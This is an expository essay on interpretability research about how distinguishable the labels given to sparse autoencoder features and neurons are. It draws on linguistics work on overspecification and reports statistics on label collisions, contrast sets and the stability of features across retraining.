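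MILAN did worse in a later test. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) generated images from each description and checked whether the neuron fired more on them than on ordinary images. MILAN's average AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 across six models, where guessing gives 0.5. Some of its descriptions were as vague as "white areas" or "similar patterns", and Kopf and colleagues think the difficulty of drawing such things probably lowered the scores. The objective alone probably doesn't explain the low scores, because CLIP-Dissect, which picks its labels from a fixed list of words, also maximises a form of weighted pointwise mutual information and scored between 0.78 and 0.95 in the same test.

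### Why people say more than they need to

People often mention properties that the hearer doesn't need to identify an object, which researchers call overspecification. Koolen, Gatt and colleagues (2011), in *Factors causing overspecification in definite descriptions*, collect figures on how often this happens. In Pechmann's 1989 experiment, with objects that differed in type, colour and size, 21% of descriptions had at least one unnecessary property. Deutsch and Pechmann had earlier found 28% when adults chose a birthday present from eight objects, and Engelhardt and colleagues found about a third. When people wrote instructions for a radio alarm, 52% of their first mentions of a part were overspecified.

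These rates depend a lot on the task. Davies and Katsos (2013) removed the features of Engelhardt's experiment that had favoured extra information, and their speakers then stopped overspecifying. The rates also depend on the property mentioned. In one study, speakers mentioned colour in 79% of cases where size was enough, but mentioned size in only 7% of cases where colour was enough.

The basic Rational Speech Act model can't explain this. Suppose a display has a big blue pin, a big red pin and a small blue pin, and the speaker means the small one. The literal listener picks it with probability 1 after hearing either "the small pin" or "the small blue pin". Adding "blue" doesn't help the listener, so any penalty for extra words makes the model's speaker less likely to include it.

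Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, drop the assumption that a word is simply true or false of an object. They give "small" a value of 0.8 for a small pin and 0.2 for a big one, because what counts as small depends on the comparison. "Blue" is more reliable, with a value of 0.99 for a blue pin and 0.01 for a red one. When a description uses both words, their values are multiplied. With these values, the literal listener picks the small blue pin with probability 0.67 after hearing "small" and 0.80 after hearing "small blue". For the big red pin, "red" alone already gives 0.98 and "big red" gives 0.99, so a slight penalty on the extra word is enough to rule it out.

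Degen and colleagues print different probabilities: 0.48 and 0.50 for the small blue pin, and 0.57 and 0.52 for the big red one. These come from exponentiating each value before rescaling. Either way, adding colour to size helps, while adding size to colour barely helps or makes things worse.

The researchers tested the account on 58 pairs of people playing an online game, in which one player typed a message and the other clicked on the object it described. In about 2,000 messages, speakers mentioned colour unnecessarily far more often than size, especially when the other objects varied more in colour. The model's predictions correlated with the observed rates at 0.99 across conditions, though the researchers had fitted its five adjustable parameters to the same data. The best-fitting penalty for mentioning a property was close to zero. On the scale of the example with units a, b and c, it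 is about 0.001 per word, far below the 0.55 at which the generic label becomes the preferred choice.

Pechmann attributed redundant descriptions to speakers starting to talk too early. If that is the only cause, people writing explanations of model units have no reason to be redundant too. Koolen and colleagues found that written descriptions were as redundant as spoken ones, which counts slightly against Pechmann's account, since writers have time to revise.

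If Degen and colleagues are right, an extra property is useful whenever the necessary one is hard to judge, and for model units it often is. Suppose a unit fires on English animate nouns, and the only other unit in the contrast set fires on French inanimate ones. "Animate nouns" is enough in principle to tell them apart, but readers disagree about words like "committees". If animacy has a value of only 0.8, a reader given this label picks the right unit with probability 0.80. Adding "English" raises that to more than 0.99, if language is as reliable as colour.

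Extra words can also slow a reader down. Fukumura and Carminati (2021), in *Overspecification and incremental referential processing*, tracked people's eyes as they followed spoken instructions to click on an object. Adding a colour to a pattern that was already sufficient made people faster if they heard the description before seeing the display, but slower if they heard it while looking at the display. Adding a pattern to a sufficient colour slowed them in both cases. A judge who reads an explanation and then sorts texts is more like the people who heard the description first, so an additional property may well help if it is as easy to spot as a colour. The language of a text is probably that easy to spot, but animacy probably isn't.

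People are also more likely to mention what is unusual. When only one banana is in view, they almost always call it "the blue banana" if it is blue, but never "the yellow banana" if it is yellow. The Qwen feature that fires on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't" is unusual in the same way. The description "negative contractions" might be enough to tell it from every other feature in its dictionary, but a reader will think of typical contractions and wrongly expect the feature to fire on "won't".

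The comparison with pins is limited because a speaker can see that the pin is blue, whereas an explainer infers each property from a sample of texts. Each extra property is therefore another claim that may be false of the unit.

### The question being answered

Nie, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2020) argue in *Pragmatic Issue-Sensitive Image Captioning* that how much a caption should say depends on the question it has to answer. For example, a caption that mentions a player's ethnicity may be out of place in a match report but appropriate in an article about diversity in athletics. They represent a question as a partition, which groups together all the images that have the same answer. If the question is about colour and shape, all the red squares form one group, whatever their size. "A red square" then answers the question, while "a square" leaves out the colour and "a small red square" adds the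 size, which isn't needed.

The speaker in their model no longer has to lead the listener to one particular image. Any image in the right group will do. If $Q(s)$ is the group that contains the referent, the listener's part of the utility becomes

$$U_Q(u;s) = \log \sum_{s' \in Q(s)} P_L(s' \mid u)$$

In one version, Nie and colleagues added a second term that rewards captions for spreading the listener's probability evenly over the group, which discourages needless detail.

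They tested this on photographs of birds, with questions about features such as wing colour or bill shape. People read a question and a caption, without seeing the picture, and tried to answer. Captions from an ordinary captioning program gave them the answer 20.9% of the time. Captions from a program designed to make the picture identifiable, without knowing the question, did so 24.5% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. When the program took the question into account, the figure rose to 42.1%, or 44.0% with the term against needless detail. For captions that people had written without knowing the question, it was 33.3%. So trying to single out a picture did little to help readers answer a particular question about it.

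The term meant to discourage needless detail didn't clearly work, though. Adding it lowered the score from 18.7 to 16.6 on an automatic measure of how well captions avoided other topics.

The same formula applies to units a, b and c. The table gives the probability that a literal listener ends up with the right answer about unit a:

| Question | Units with the same answer as a | "plural nouns" | "plural animate nouns" | "English plural animate nouns" |
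|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which unit is it? | none | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Does it fire only on animate nouns? | b | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it fire only on plural nouns? | b, c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the first question, the middle label was never the best choice. For the question about animate nouns, the middle label is best as long as the penalty per word is below 0.41, because "English" no longer adds anything. For the question about plurals, "plural nouns" is the best label whatever the penalty, and it does no harm that all three units share it. A researcher who wants to switch off every unit that fires only on plural nouns can use the shared label, but one who wants to switch off b and keep a can't.

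In a related concession, McCann says that a model may represent the same concept in several layers as part of one mechanism. A collision between those features then reflects the model's structure as well as the labels.

How much an explanation should say also depends on what the reader already knows. In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) imagine a patient who at first has to describe a medicine bottle to a visiting nurse by its size, colour, label and location. After a week, "back meds" is enough. A team that has studied one feature for a month could use a nickname that would mean nothing to someone new to the feature dictionary.

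In detection scoring, an explanation has to distinguish the texts on which the unit fires from those on which it doesn't. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" covers all six pictures, but the neuron fires on only three of them. "Dog" covers only pictures on which the neuron fires, but it misses the cat. "Pet" is the only one of the three labels that sorts all six pictures correctly.

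Now suppose the other neurons in the contrast set respond to vehicles and plants. "Animal" then singles out the neuron, although it is wrong about the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

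## How often one explanation fits many units

In May 2026 McCann counted how many features share a label in a public collection of 722 features. The features come from SAEs for two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, and researchers had labelled them by hand for an earlier project. The collection has 235 different labels. Of the 722 features, 593 (82.1%) share their label with at least one other, and 101 have the label "plural nouns".

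Collision, where several units share one label, is the reverse of polysemanticity, where one unit has several meanings. Either can occur without the other. The invented features for "don't stop" and "won't stop" each have one clear meaning, but they collide if they get the same label. A neuron that fires on recipes, Korean and square brackets is polysemantic, but a label listing all three would probably be unique.

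### What a label leaves open

McCann calls all the features that carry the same label a collision cluster. If $E(f)$ is the label of feature $f$, its cluster is

$$C_E(f)=\{\,g : E(g)=E(f)\,\}$$

These are the fifteen largest clusters. A site is one component of a particular layer, such as its attention output or feed-forward block.

| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
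| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| plural NPs (noun phrases) | 19 | 7 |
| plural inanimate nouns | 19 | 9 |
| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 |
| plural subjects | 18 | 5 |
| singular animate nouns | 18 | 10 |
| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 |
| singular subjects | 13 | 4 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| singular gendered animate nouns | 9 | 5 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 |
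| "he" | 9 | 1 |
| singular nouns | 8 | 7 |

McCann reports a mean cluster size of 3.07, which is 722 features divided by 235 labels. The median is 1, because 129 of the labels belong to a single feature. But these are averages over labels, and someone who looks up a feature is much more likely to land in a big cluster. In the same way, a school with nine classes of one pupil and one class of 91 has an average class size of 10, though nearly all its pupils sit in the class of 91. If $n_a$ is the number of features with label $a$ and $N$ is the total, the average over features is

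$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_a n_a^2$$

The squares of the fifteen sizes in the table add up to 14,588, so this average is at least 20. With the remaining features included, it is about 22.

McCann also measures in bits how far a label narrows down the choice. One bit halves the number of candidates, so picking one of $N$ equally likely features takes $\log_2 N$ bits. Someone who has read label $a$ still has $n_a$ candidates left, and needs another $\log_2 n_a$ bits. The resolution of the labels is the average difference:

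$$I(F;A)=\log_2 N-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Suppose there are four features, two labelled "plural nouns", one "she" and one "he". Picking one of the four takes 2 bits. Half the time the label fits two features, and picking between them takes 1 more bit. Otherwise the label fits only one feature, and no more bits are needed. The average remainder is therefore 0.5 bits, and the resolution is 1.5 bits. For the 722 features, picking one takes 9.50 bits and the average remainder is 2.85 bits, so the resolution is 6.65 bits. A remainder of 2.85 bits is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

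The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of the missing 2.85 bits. The loss also splits by cause. If all 235 labels covered equally many features, the resolution would be $\log_2 235 = 7.88$ bits, so 1.62 bits are missing because there are too few labels. The other 1.23 bits are missing because a few labels cover a large share of the features.

McCann gives the resolution as 70% of the maximum, which sounds better than it is. Suppose a reader has the list of all 722 features with their labels, is told one label, and guesses at random among the features that carry it. Label $a$ comes up with probability $n_a/N$, and the guess is then right with probability $1/n_a$, so the overall chance of finding the right feature is

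$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{n_a}=\frac{235}{722}=32.5\%$$

Without a label the chance would be 0.14%, so the labels help a lot, but they still fail two times out of three. The percentage of maximum bits is hard to compare between collections because it rises with the number of features. In a dictionary of 262,144 features, the same remainder of 2.85 bits would count as 84% resolution.

### Features picked for the same job

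Thirteen of the fifteen labels in the table are about singular and plural, and the other two are "she" and "he". A random sample of features would be unlikely to look this uniform. The labels are so similar because of how the labelled features were selected.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the features that make a model choose, for example, "is" over "are". They gave the models pairs of texts that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For every feature, they estimated how much the model's preference between the two verb forms would change if the feature took its value from the other text. They kept and labelled the features with large effects, which together form what they call a circuit. For subjects separated from their verbs by a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", the circuits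 they studied had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, including some nodes for what the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

They also labelled features that influence a classifier that tells professors from nurses. The classifier had learned to rely on gender because its training biographies were all of male professors and female nurses. This circuit had 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. Many of them responded to gendered pronouns and names, which is presumably where "she" and "he" come from.

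The SAEs that Marks and colleagues used have about 1.9 million features in total. The labelled features are roughly 0.04% of these and were picked because they do similar things, so 82.1% is a poor estimate of how many features share a label in general. A random sample would be misleading in the other direction. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features and every label belongs to exactly two of them. In a random sample of 100, each feature has only a 1% chance of appearing alongside the other feature with its label, so almost no label would appear to be shared.

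The cluster sizes are more reliable than the percentage, because labelling more features in the same way can only make a cluster larger. These two models therefore have at least 101 features that a careful person would label "plural nouns".

The purpose of the labels also matters. According to the README of the project's code, they are mainly for drawing the circuits, and the diagrams in an earlier version of the paper (2024) keep similar features as separate nodes. Shared labels work well in such a diagram because they show the reader which nodes detect a noun's number and which promote a verb form. They also suited the classifier. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of its 67 Pythia features irrelevant to profession and switched them all off, without having to tell one "she" feature from another. As a result, the classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the professions rose from 61.9% to 88.5%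 on biographies balanced by gender.

Marks and colleagues warn that labels may vary with the annotator and the task. Given a feature that fires on plural nouns in algebra texts, someone studying verb agreement will write "plural nouns", while someone studying how models do mathematics might well write "algebra".

### Knowing the model and the layer

McCann's headline figures pool the two models, as if a reader didn't know which model a feature belonged to. When the models are taken separately, the labels reach 80.9% of the maximum resolution in Pythia and 61.8% in Gemma. That leaves about 1.6 bits unresolved in Pythia and 3.4 in Gemma, or roughly 3 and 10 equally likely candidates. Pooling makes little difference to the average over all the features, which is about 2.7 bits with the models separate and 2.85 with them pooled. McCann attributes the difference between the models to the collection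 having more Gemma features from the same conceptual area.

(The conversion uses McCann's counts of 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features. These add up to 747, not 722, and the one duplicate entry that McCann mentions doesn't explain the gap. The remainders barely change if the missing 25 come from either model.)

Pooling the layers matters more. McCann correctly argues that features with the same label in different layers can't be the same feature, since each SAE belongs to one layer, but a reader who knows the layer can tell them apart. The table allows a rough correction. McCann's text describes the 18 sites of "plural nouns" as 18 layers, but the original table's caption defines sites as combinations of layer and component. The table's fifteen labels cover 326 features, and the site counts add up to 102, so there are 102 different combinations of label and site. A reader who guesses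 the feature from its label alone is right 15/326 = 4.6% of the time, which rises to 102/326 = 31.3% if the reader also knows the site.

For the whole collection, knowing the site as well as the label raises the chance from 32.5% to somewhere between 45% and 69%, depending on how the rarer labels are spread over sites. Anyone looking up a feature normally knows which SAE it came from, so I would apply the 32.5% figure only to labels given without a site, such as a paper's mention of "a plural-noun feature".

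For some labels, knowing the location doesn't help distinguish the features. All ten "she" features are at one site, as are all nine "he" features. Of the 106 labels shared by more than one feature, 46 appear in only one layer.

### Wording and notes

McCann treats two labels as the same only if they match exactly, which misses paraphrases. For example, "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels, with 18, 14 and 9 features. If they mean the same thing, they form one cluster of 41 features.

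Exact matching also misses features that a label fits but that carry a different label. Only 101 features are labelled "plural nouns", but the label is also true of the 36 labelled "plural animate nouns" and the 19 labelled "plural inanimate nouns", so it fits at least 156. Under the classic definition of a distinguishing description, all 156 count.

The count leaves out the annotators' notes, which sometimes record differences between features that share a label. Seventy features have a note, and 39 of these notes qualify the label with words like "mostly" or "except". Among the "plural nouns" features, the notes mention "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "mainly in PPs [prepositional phrases], object position".

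Adding the notes to the labels would help only a little, because more than 90% of the features have no note. Even if every note were unique, there would be at most 305 different descriptions, and a reader who guessed would be right at most 42% of the time. At least 63% of the features would still share a description with another feature.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a process that could produce features like these. An SAE may learn several features for colour instead of one, each firing on colour only in a certain context, such as gendered language or a particular position in a sentence. In one of the paper's examples, one feature is for "the" as a definite article and another is for possessive contexts. They fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. An annotator who noticed only what such features have in common would give them all the same label, even though the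 texts they fire on are easy to tell apart. "Plural nouns" in algebra and "plural nouns" in scientific writing may be a case of this, but nobody has checked.

### Labels written by machines

McCann expects units to share machine-written labels at least as often as these human ones, and probably more often, but did not test this. McCann argues that automated explainers are given fewer activations than the annotators saw and are optimised for scores that don't penalise shared labels. The first reason is doubtful because, at least for the classifier, Marks and colleagues worked from the texts on which each feature fired most strongly and the feature's effects on the output, so they had not seen everything it fires on either.

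The length of explanations is another reason to doubt the forecast, at least for exact matches. The human labels average three words, while machine-written explanations often have ten or more, and long texts rarely match word for word.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked at SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and found more than 150 features whose labels mention coffee. Most of the labels differ at least slightly. Three features have the label "references to coffee", and the paper also quotes "references to coffee and its cultural significance" for one feature in layer 18 and another in layer 27. Identical labels therefore seem much rarer here than among the human labels, even though all these features concern one topic.

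But different wording doesn't guarantee that a reader can tell the features apart. Layer 18 has five coffee features, all from one SAE and all with different labels:

- drinks: "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee"
- mentions: "mentions of coffee and related terms"
- experiences: "references to coffee and coffee-related experiences"
- cafés: "references to cafés and coffee culture"
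- significance: "references to coffee and its cultural significance"

For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that should suit it better than the others. The terms for cafés included "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar", and those for drinks included "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew". They then measured how strongly all five features fired on each set, after rescaling the activations to make the features comparable. If the labels told the features apart, the highest number in each row would be the one in bold:

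| Terms chosen for | Drinks feature | Mentions feature | Experiences feature | Cafés feature | Significance feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drinks | **0.48** | 1.89 | 3.38 | 2.58 | 0 |
| mentions | 0 | **2.02** | 1.81 | 1.15 | 1.69 |
| experiences | 1.12 | 1.45 | **0.86** | 1.81 | 0.33 |
| cafés | 0.15 | 2.50 | 2.43 | **4.18** | 0.96 |
| significance | 0.33 | 4.16 | 2.68 | 3.35 | **1.09** |

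This happens in only two of the five rows. The table also shows how the labels would do in a choice between two features. Pairing the intended feature with each of the other four in every row gives 20 comparisons. The intended feature fires more strongly in 11 of them, and chance would give 10.

The test is small, and it puts the drinks feature at a disadvantage. That feature fires after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself, so a list of isolated terms was unlikely to activate it much. Without that feature and its terms, the intended feature wins 7 of 12 comparisons, which is still close to chance, and the café label is the only clear success.

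Some of the features behave differently in ways their labels don't describe. In layer 27, the features labelled "sentences that discuss coffee experiences and related cultural practices" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance" both fire on "arabica", "robusta" and "roastery", but only the first fires on "espresso", "latte" and "cappuccino". Labelling the second "coffee beans and roasting, but not coffee drinks" might have separated the two. An explainer given both features' texts could perhaps have found that label.

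The three features labeled "references to coffee" also differ in what they fire on and in how they change the model's output. The one in layer 29 responds to the letters "coff", so it fires on "coffin" as well, and its label is wrong as well as shared. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket".

These results show a weakness in measuring resolution by exact wording. If an explainer described five identical features in five different ways, the labels would have full resolution, but a reader still couldn't tell which feature was which. For machine-written labels, a low rate of exact collisions may therefore reflect varied phrasing more than differences between the features. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, avoid this problem by comparing how similar the explanations of different features are.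 There seems to be no count yet of identical labels across a whole machine-labelled dictionary.

Such a count would also need to check whether the labels are true. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 200 random features from a dictionary of 262,000 for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's explanation was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. An inaccurate label may well be unique, but it still fails condition C1.

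## Which other units belong in the contrast set

Detection scoring tests how well an explanation distinguishes between texts, whereas a referring expression has to distinguish one unit from others. As the invented "stop" features showed, an explanation can separate the texts well and still fit several units. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". An explainer might label it "the name Tom". Suppose the same dictionary has a second feature that fires on all other occurrences of "Tom" and has the same label. Both features could then get a detection score close to 1.

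The difference would nearly disappear if a judge could test an explanation on every possible text. An explanation that sorted them all correctly could fit another unit only if that unit fired on exactly the same texts. In practice a judge sees a few dozen texts, so the result depends heavily on where the texts on which the unit doesn't fire come from.

Suppose a model has these four features, the first three in layer 12:

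- target: fires on "Tom" after "Hello"
- other Toms: fires on "Tom" anywhere else
- greeted names: fires on any first name after "Hello"
- copy: fires on the same tokens as the target, but sits in layer 13

What the target's label has to mention depends on the contrast:

| Contrast | The label has to mention | It can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| random silent texts, or texts that fire arbitrary other features | "Tom" | "Hello", the layer |
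| silent texts close in meaning | "Tom" and "Hello" | the layer |
| features in layer 12 that fire on the same tokens (greeted names) | "Tom" | "Hello", the layer |
| features in layer 12 with a similar direction or label (say, other Toms) | "Hello" | "Tom", the layer |
| every feature in layer 12 | "Tom" and "Hello" | the layer |
| every feature in the model | "Tom", "Hello" and the layer | nothing |
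| the features in one circuit | whatever sets the target apart from them | whatever they all share |

### Random and similar silent texts

Suppose the target fires on one text in 100,000, and "Tom" appears in one in 2,000. The label "the name Tom" has 100% recall if it fits every text on which the target fires, but its precision is only 2%, because the target fires on just 2% of the texts that the label fits. Detection scoring usually misses this problem, because 50 random texts on which the target doesn't fire have only about a 1 in 40 chance of including one with "Tom".

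*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* measured how often descriptions are too broad, using regular expressions (exact search patterns) as the correct answer. About half the features had nearly perfect descriptions, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of at least 99.5%. By comparison, the description "the name Tom" would score about 4%. The rest were too broad to varying degrees.

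A judge is more likely to notice the fault if the silent texts resemble the firing ones. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) selects silent sentences that are similar to firing ones for this reason. The paper addresses explanations that are too broad and ignore polysemanticity, and it reports that the closer sentences expose biases in existing methods. For the target, a good choice would be "I saw Tom yesterday", which fits "the name Tom" but does not make the target fire.

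The delphi library can also look for such texts. According to its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, it converts each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then picks the texts that don't make the unit fire but are nearest to those that do.

McCann distinguishes this from a comparison of units, because the silent texts don't come from any particular feature. The distinction matters little for the feature for other Toms. That feature fires on "I saw Tom yesterday", so a label that correctly excludes this sentence also rules out the feature. But no silent text can rule out the copy in layer 13, which never fires without the target, or any other feature that fires only on some of the target's texts.

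### Intruder detection

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) take the contrasting text from other features and use no explanation. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't.

In each round, a person or a model sees five 32-token snippets and tries to pick out the intruder. Four snippets activate the feature at roughly the same strength, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. If the feature responds to units of measurement, the four might include "10 tons of wheat" and "2 g of sand", and the intruder might be "The dog was walking in". Random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time.

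The two researchers did the task for 105 features of SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the other four snippets came from the strongest tenth of the firings. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were mostly lower than people's but put the features in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

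In an earlier version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) also compared two people's scores on 40 features. The scores correlated at 0.87, which is encouraging, though each feature had only three to five rounds. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

Requiring the intruder to activate other features rules out very little. In these SAEs, up to 32 features fire on every token, so nearly any text that doesn't activate the feature being tested qualifies. A snippet about a dog is easy to tell from snippets about weights, but one that activates a feature for prices would be harder. People still missed more than a third of the intruders, so some features would probably be hard to tell from their neighbours even for someone looking at the texts themselves.

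The marks in the snippets may also make the task easier. They surround the firing tokens in the four snippets and random tokens in the intruder. Chen found that a rule that only counts marks reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on Neuronpedia's fuzzing data. Paulo and Belrose gave the intruder about as many marks as the other snippets, so counting should help much less in their task, but marks on random tokens may still stand out.

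Their 2025 version also gives a reason to doubt texts that a program picks as close in meaning. In a related test, they replaced the judge with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model whose scores correlated at only 0.48 with people's intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for Claude's. They suspect that the embeddings reflect the general context more than the tokens on which the feature fires. The delphi documentation uses the same model in its example settings. For the target, a search with this model might return other greetings and miss "I saw Tom yesterday".

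### Neighbours by firing, direction and label

Researchers can also choose the other features first and then look for texts that fire them. McCann takes the features whose firing overlaps most with the target's, as measured by Jaccard similarity. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of tokens on which two features fire, this is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose the target fires on 100 tokens of a test corpus:

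| Other feature | Tokens it fires on | Shared with the target | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| greeted names | 400 | 100 | 100/400 = 0.25 |
| all proper names | 50,000 | 100 | 100/50,000 = 0.002 |
| other Toms | 1,900 | 0 | 0/2,000 = 0 |

The feature for other Toms comes last, although it is the most likely to share the target's label. McCann expects features with the same label to fire on similar texts, but features that split a concept fire in different places. The two features for "the" mentioned earlier rarely fired together (their Jaccard similarity is about 0.02). A contrast set chosen by overlap could therefore leave out features that share the target's label.

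Jaccard similarity also counts weak and strong firings equally, although they can mean different things. In one version of Paulo and Belrose's task, all five snippets fired the feature, four strongly and the intruder only weakly. Llama 3.1 70B still found the intruder up to 51% of the time.

Another measure is the cosine similarity of two features' directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. When it is high, the two features add nearly the same thing to the rebuilt activation, even if they never fire together. This measure could find the feature for other Toms. Neuronpedia lists the nearest features by this measure on a feature's page.

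*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much harder such neighbours make detection. In each of eight models, the researchers took 100 random features and tested their explanations against two kinds of text that did not activate the feature. Some texts were random, and the others activated a feature with a similar direction. When Qwen wrote the explanations and Mistral judged them, the average AUROC was 0.79 against the random texts and 0.68 against the texts that activated a neighbour. With the roles swapped, it was 0.76 and 0.68. Guessing gives 0.5, so the explanations lost about 30% to 40% of their advantage over guessing.

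With Qwen as the explainer, the harder texts also removed Gemma 2 9B's lead over GPT-2. Gemma scored 0.833 against random texts and GPT-2 scored 0.753, but against the neighbours' texts they scored 0.675 and 0.677. A higher score against random texts may therefore be weak evidence that an explanation separates similar features. These SAEs had only four times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and larger dictionaries probably contain closer neighbours.

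A third way to find neighbours is to compare the wording of their labels. On Neuronpedia, a feature in layer 2 of Pythia 70M has the label "phrases indicating sources or origins", and another in layer 4 has the label "phrases related to referencing sources or documentation". Someone searching the site for a feature about sources could easily confuse the two, whether or not they fire on the same texts.

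But when researchers choose the contrast set by the wording of labels, a bad label can make its own test easier. If an explainer wrongly labelled the target "greetings", its neighbours would be other features about greetings, and the feature for other Toms would probably be left out. For grading, it seems better to choose the neighbours by both firing and direction, before anyone writes the label.

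### One layer, the whole dictionary or a circuit

Comparing a feature with its whole dictionary, rather than with a few neighbours, adds less difficulty than it might seem, because most of the dictionary is easy to rule out. A topic that fits one feature in 1,000 leaves about 16 candidates in a dictionary of 16,384 features, and about 262 in one of 262,144. The rest of the explanation only has to separate the target from these.

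One of Chen's experiments supports this. A judge used explanations to predict how strongly each of 49 features fired on ordinary web text. The predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right explanations, but only at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. So the explanations contained information specific to their features. But most of the 49 features were presumably unrelated to each other, so the result is much weaker evidence that an explanation separates its feature from similar ones.

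Checking an explanation against the whole dictionary is still a lot of work, because nobody knows in advance which 16 features will remain after filtering by topic. Checking it against a short list of neighbours is practical, but can only show that the explanation distinguishes the feature from the others on that list.

Extending the contrast set to other layers brings in features like the copy. Cosine similarity can help find them, but it may overstate how well features match in Gemma Scope, a popular collection of SAEs. In work on retraining described below, Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind told them every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Features in different layers may therefore match partly because their SAEs had the same initial values.

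If the contrast set is only the other features in a circuit, it is smaller, but its members can still be hard to tell apart. In the agreement circuits that Marks and colleagues studied, "plural" rules out few of the features. A label has to specify whether a feature detects a plural noun or promotes a plural verb, and often in which context. In a circuit for recalling capital cities, "plural nouns" might be enough. The reader of a circuit diagram also knows what the circuit is for, so the labels don't have to repeat it.

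### Splitting and absorption

A label can remain true but become ambiguous in a larger dictionary. In the SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature for San Francisco became two in a larger dictionary and eleven in the largest, which had about 34 million features. Researchers call this feature splitting. If all eleven features had the label "San Francisco", a reader guessing among them would pick the right one 9% of the time. Ronge and colleagues point out that SAE training puts no limit on how similar two features can be.

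*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports that larger SAEs learn both features similar to those of a smaller SAE and entirely new ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that 59% of the features in a dictionary of 512, and 73% in one of 4,096, had a match in every larger dictionary it tested. But even a feature with a match in a larger dictionary can gain new neighbours there, so its label may need another word too.

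Sometimes a specific feature also changes what a general one fires on. This is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". The "lion" feature can fire on that word in place of the general feature. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes the result as a loss of recall, because the general feature misses some of the cases it should cover.

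The label "words that start with L" would still do well against random silent texts, because few of them contain the word "lion". It would fail badly against the texts that fire the "lion" feature, because "lion" fits the label but doesn't fire the feature being labeled. A correct label would be "words that start with L, except 'lion'". Nobody would think of that exception from the firing texts alone, and checking which features overlap wouldn't help, since these two never fire on the same token.

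### Different features after retraining

Even with the same model, data and dictionary size, an SAE can learn different features if its training starts from a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as shared if it had a partner in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in the direction it adds to the output and in the weights that determine when it fires. Only 30% of features were shared for a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, and 42% were shared for Pythia 160M, with about 32,000. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features appeared in only one of them.

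Some features without a partner had good explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 on detection. The matching procedure paired it with a feature in the other SAE that fired on single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. "The feature for country names in Supreme Court citations" may therefore pick out one feature in the first SAE and none in the second.

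Later studies found more agreement, at least in smaller dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. They compared only the directions that features add to the output, which is a somewhat looser criterion than Paulo and Belrose's.

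*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found matches in a second run for 91.8% of features in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The largest dictionary also let twice as many features fire at once, which may explain part of the drop. Paulo and Belrose had found that enlarging the dictionary and letting more features fire at once both reduce the overlap between runs, while longer training increases it.

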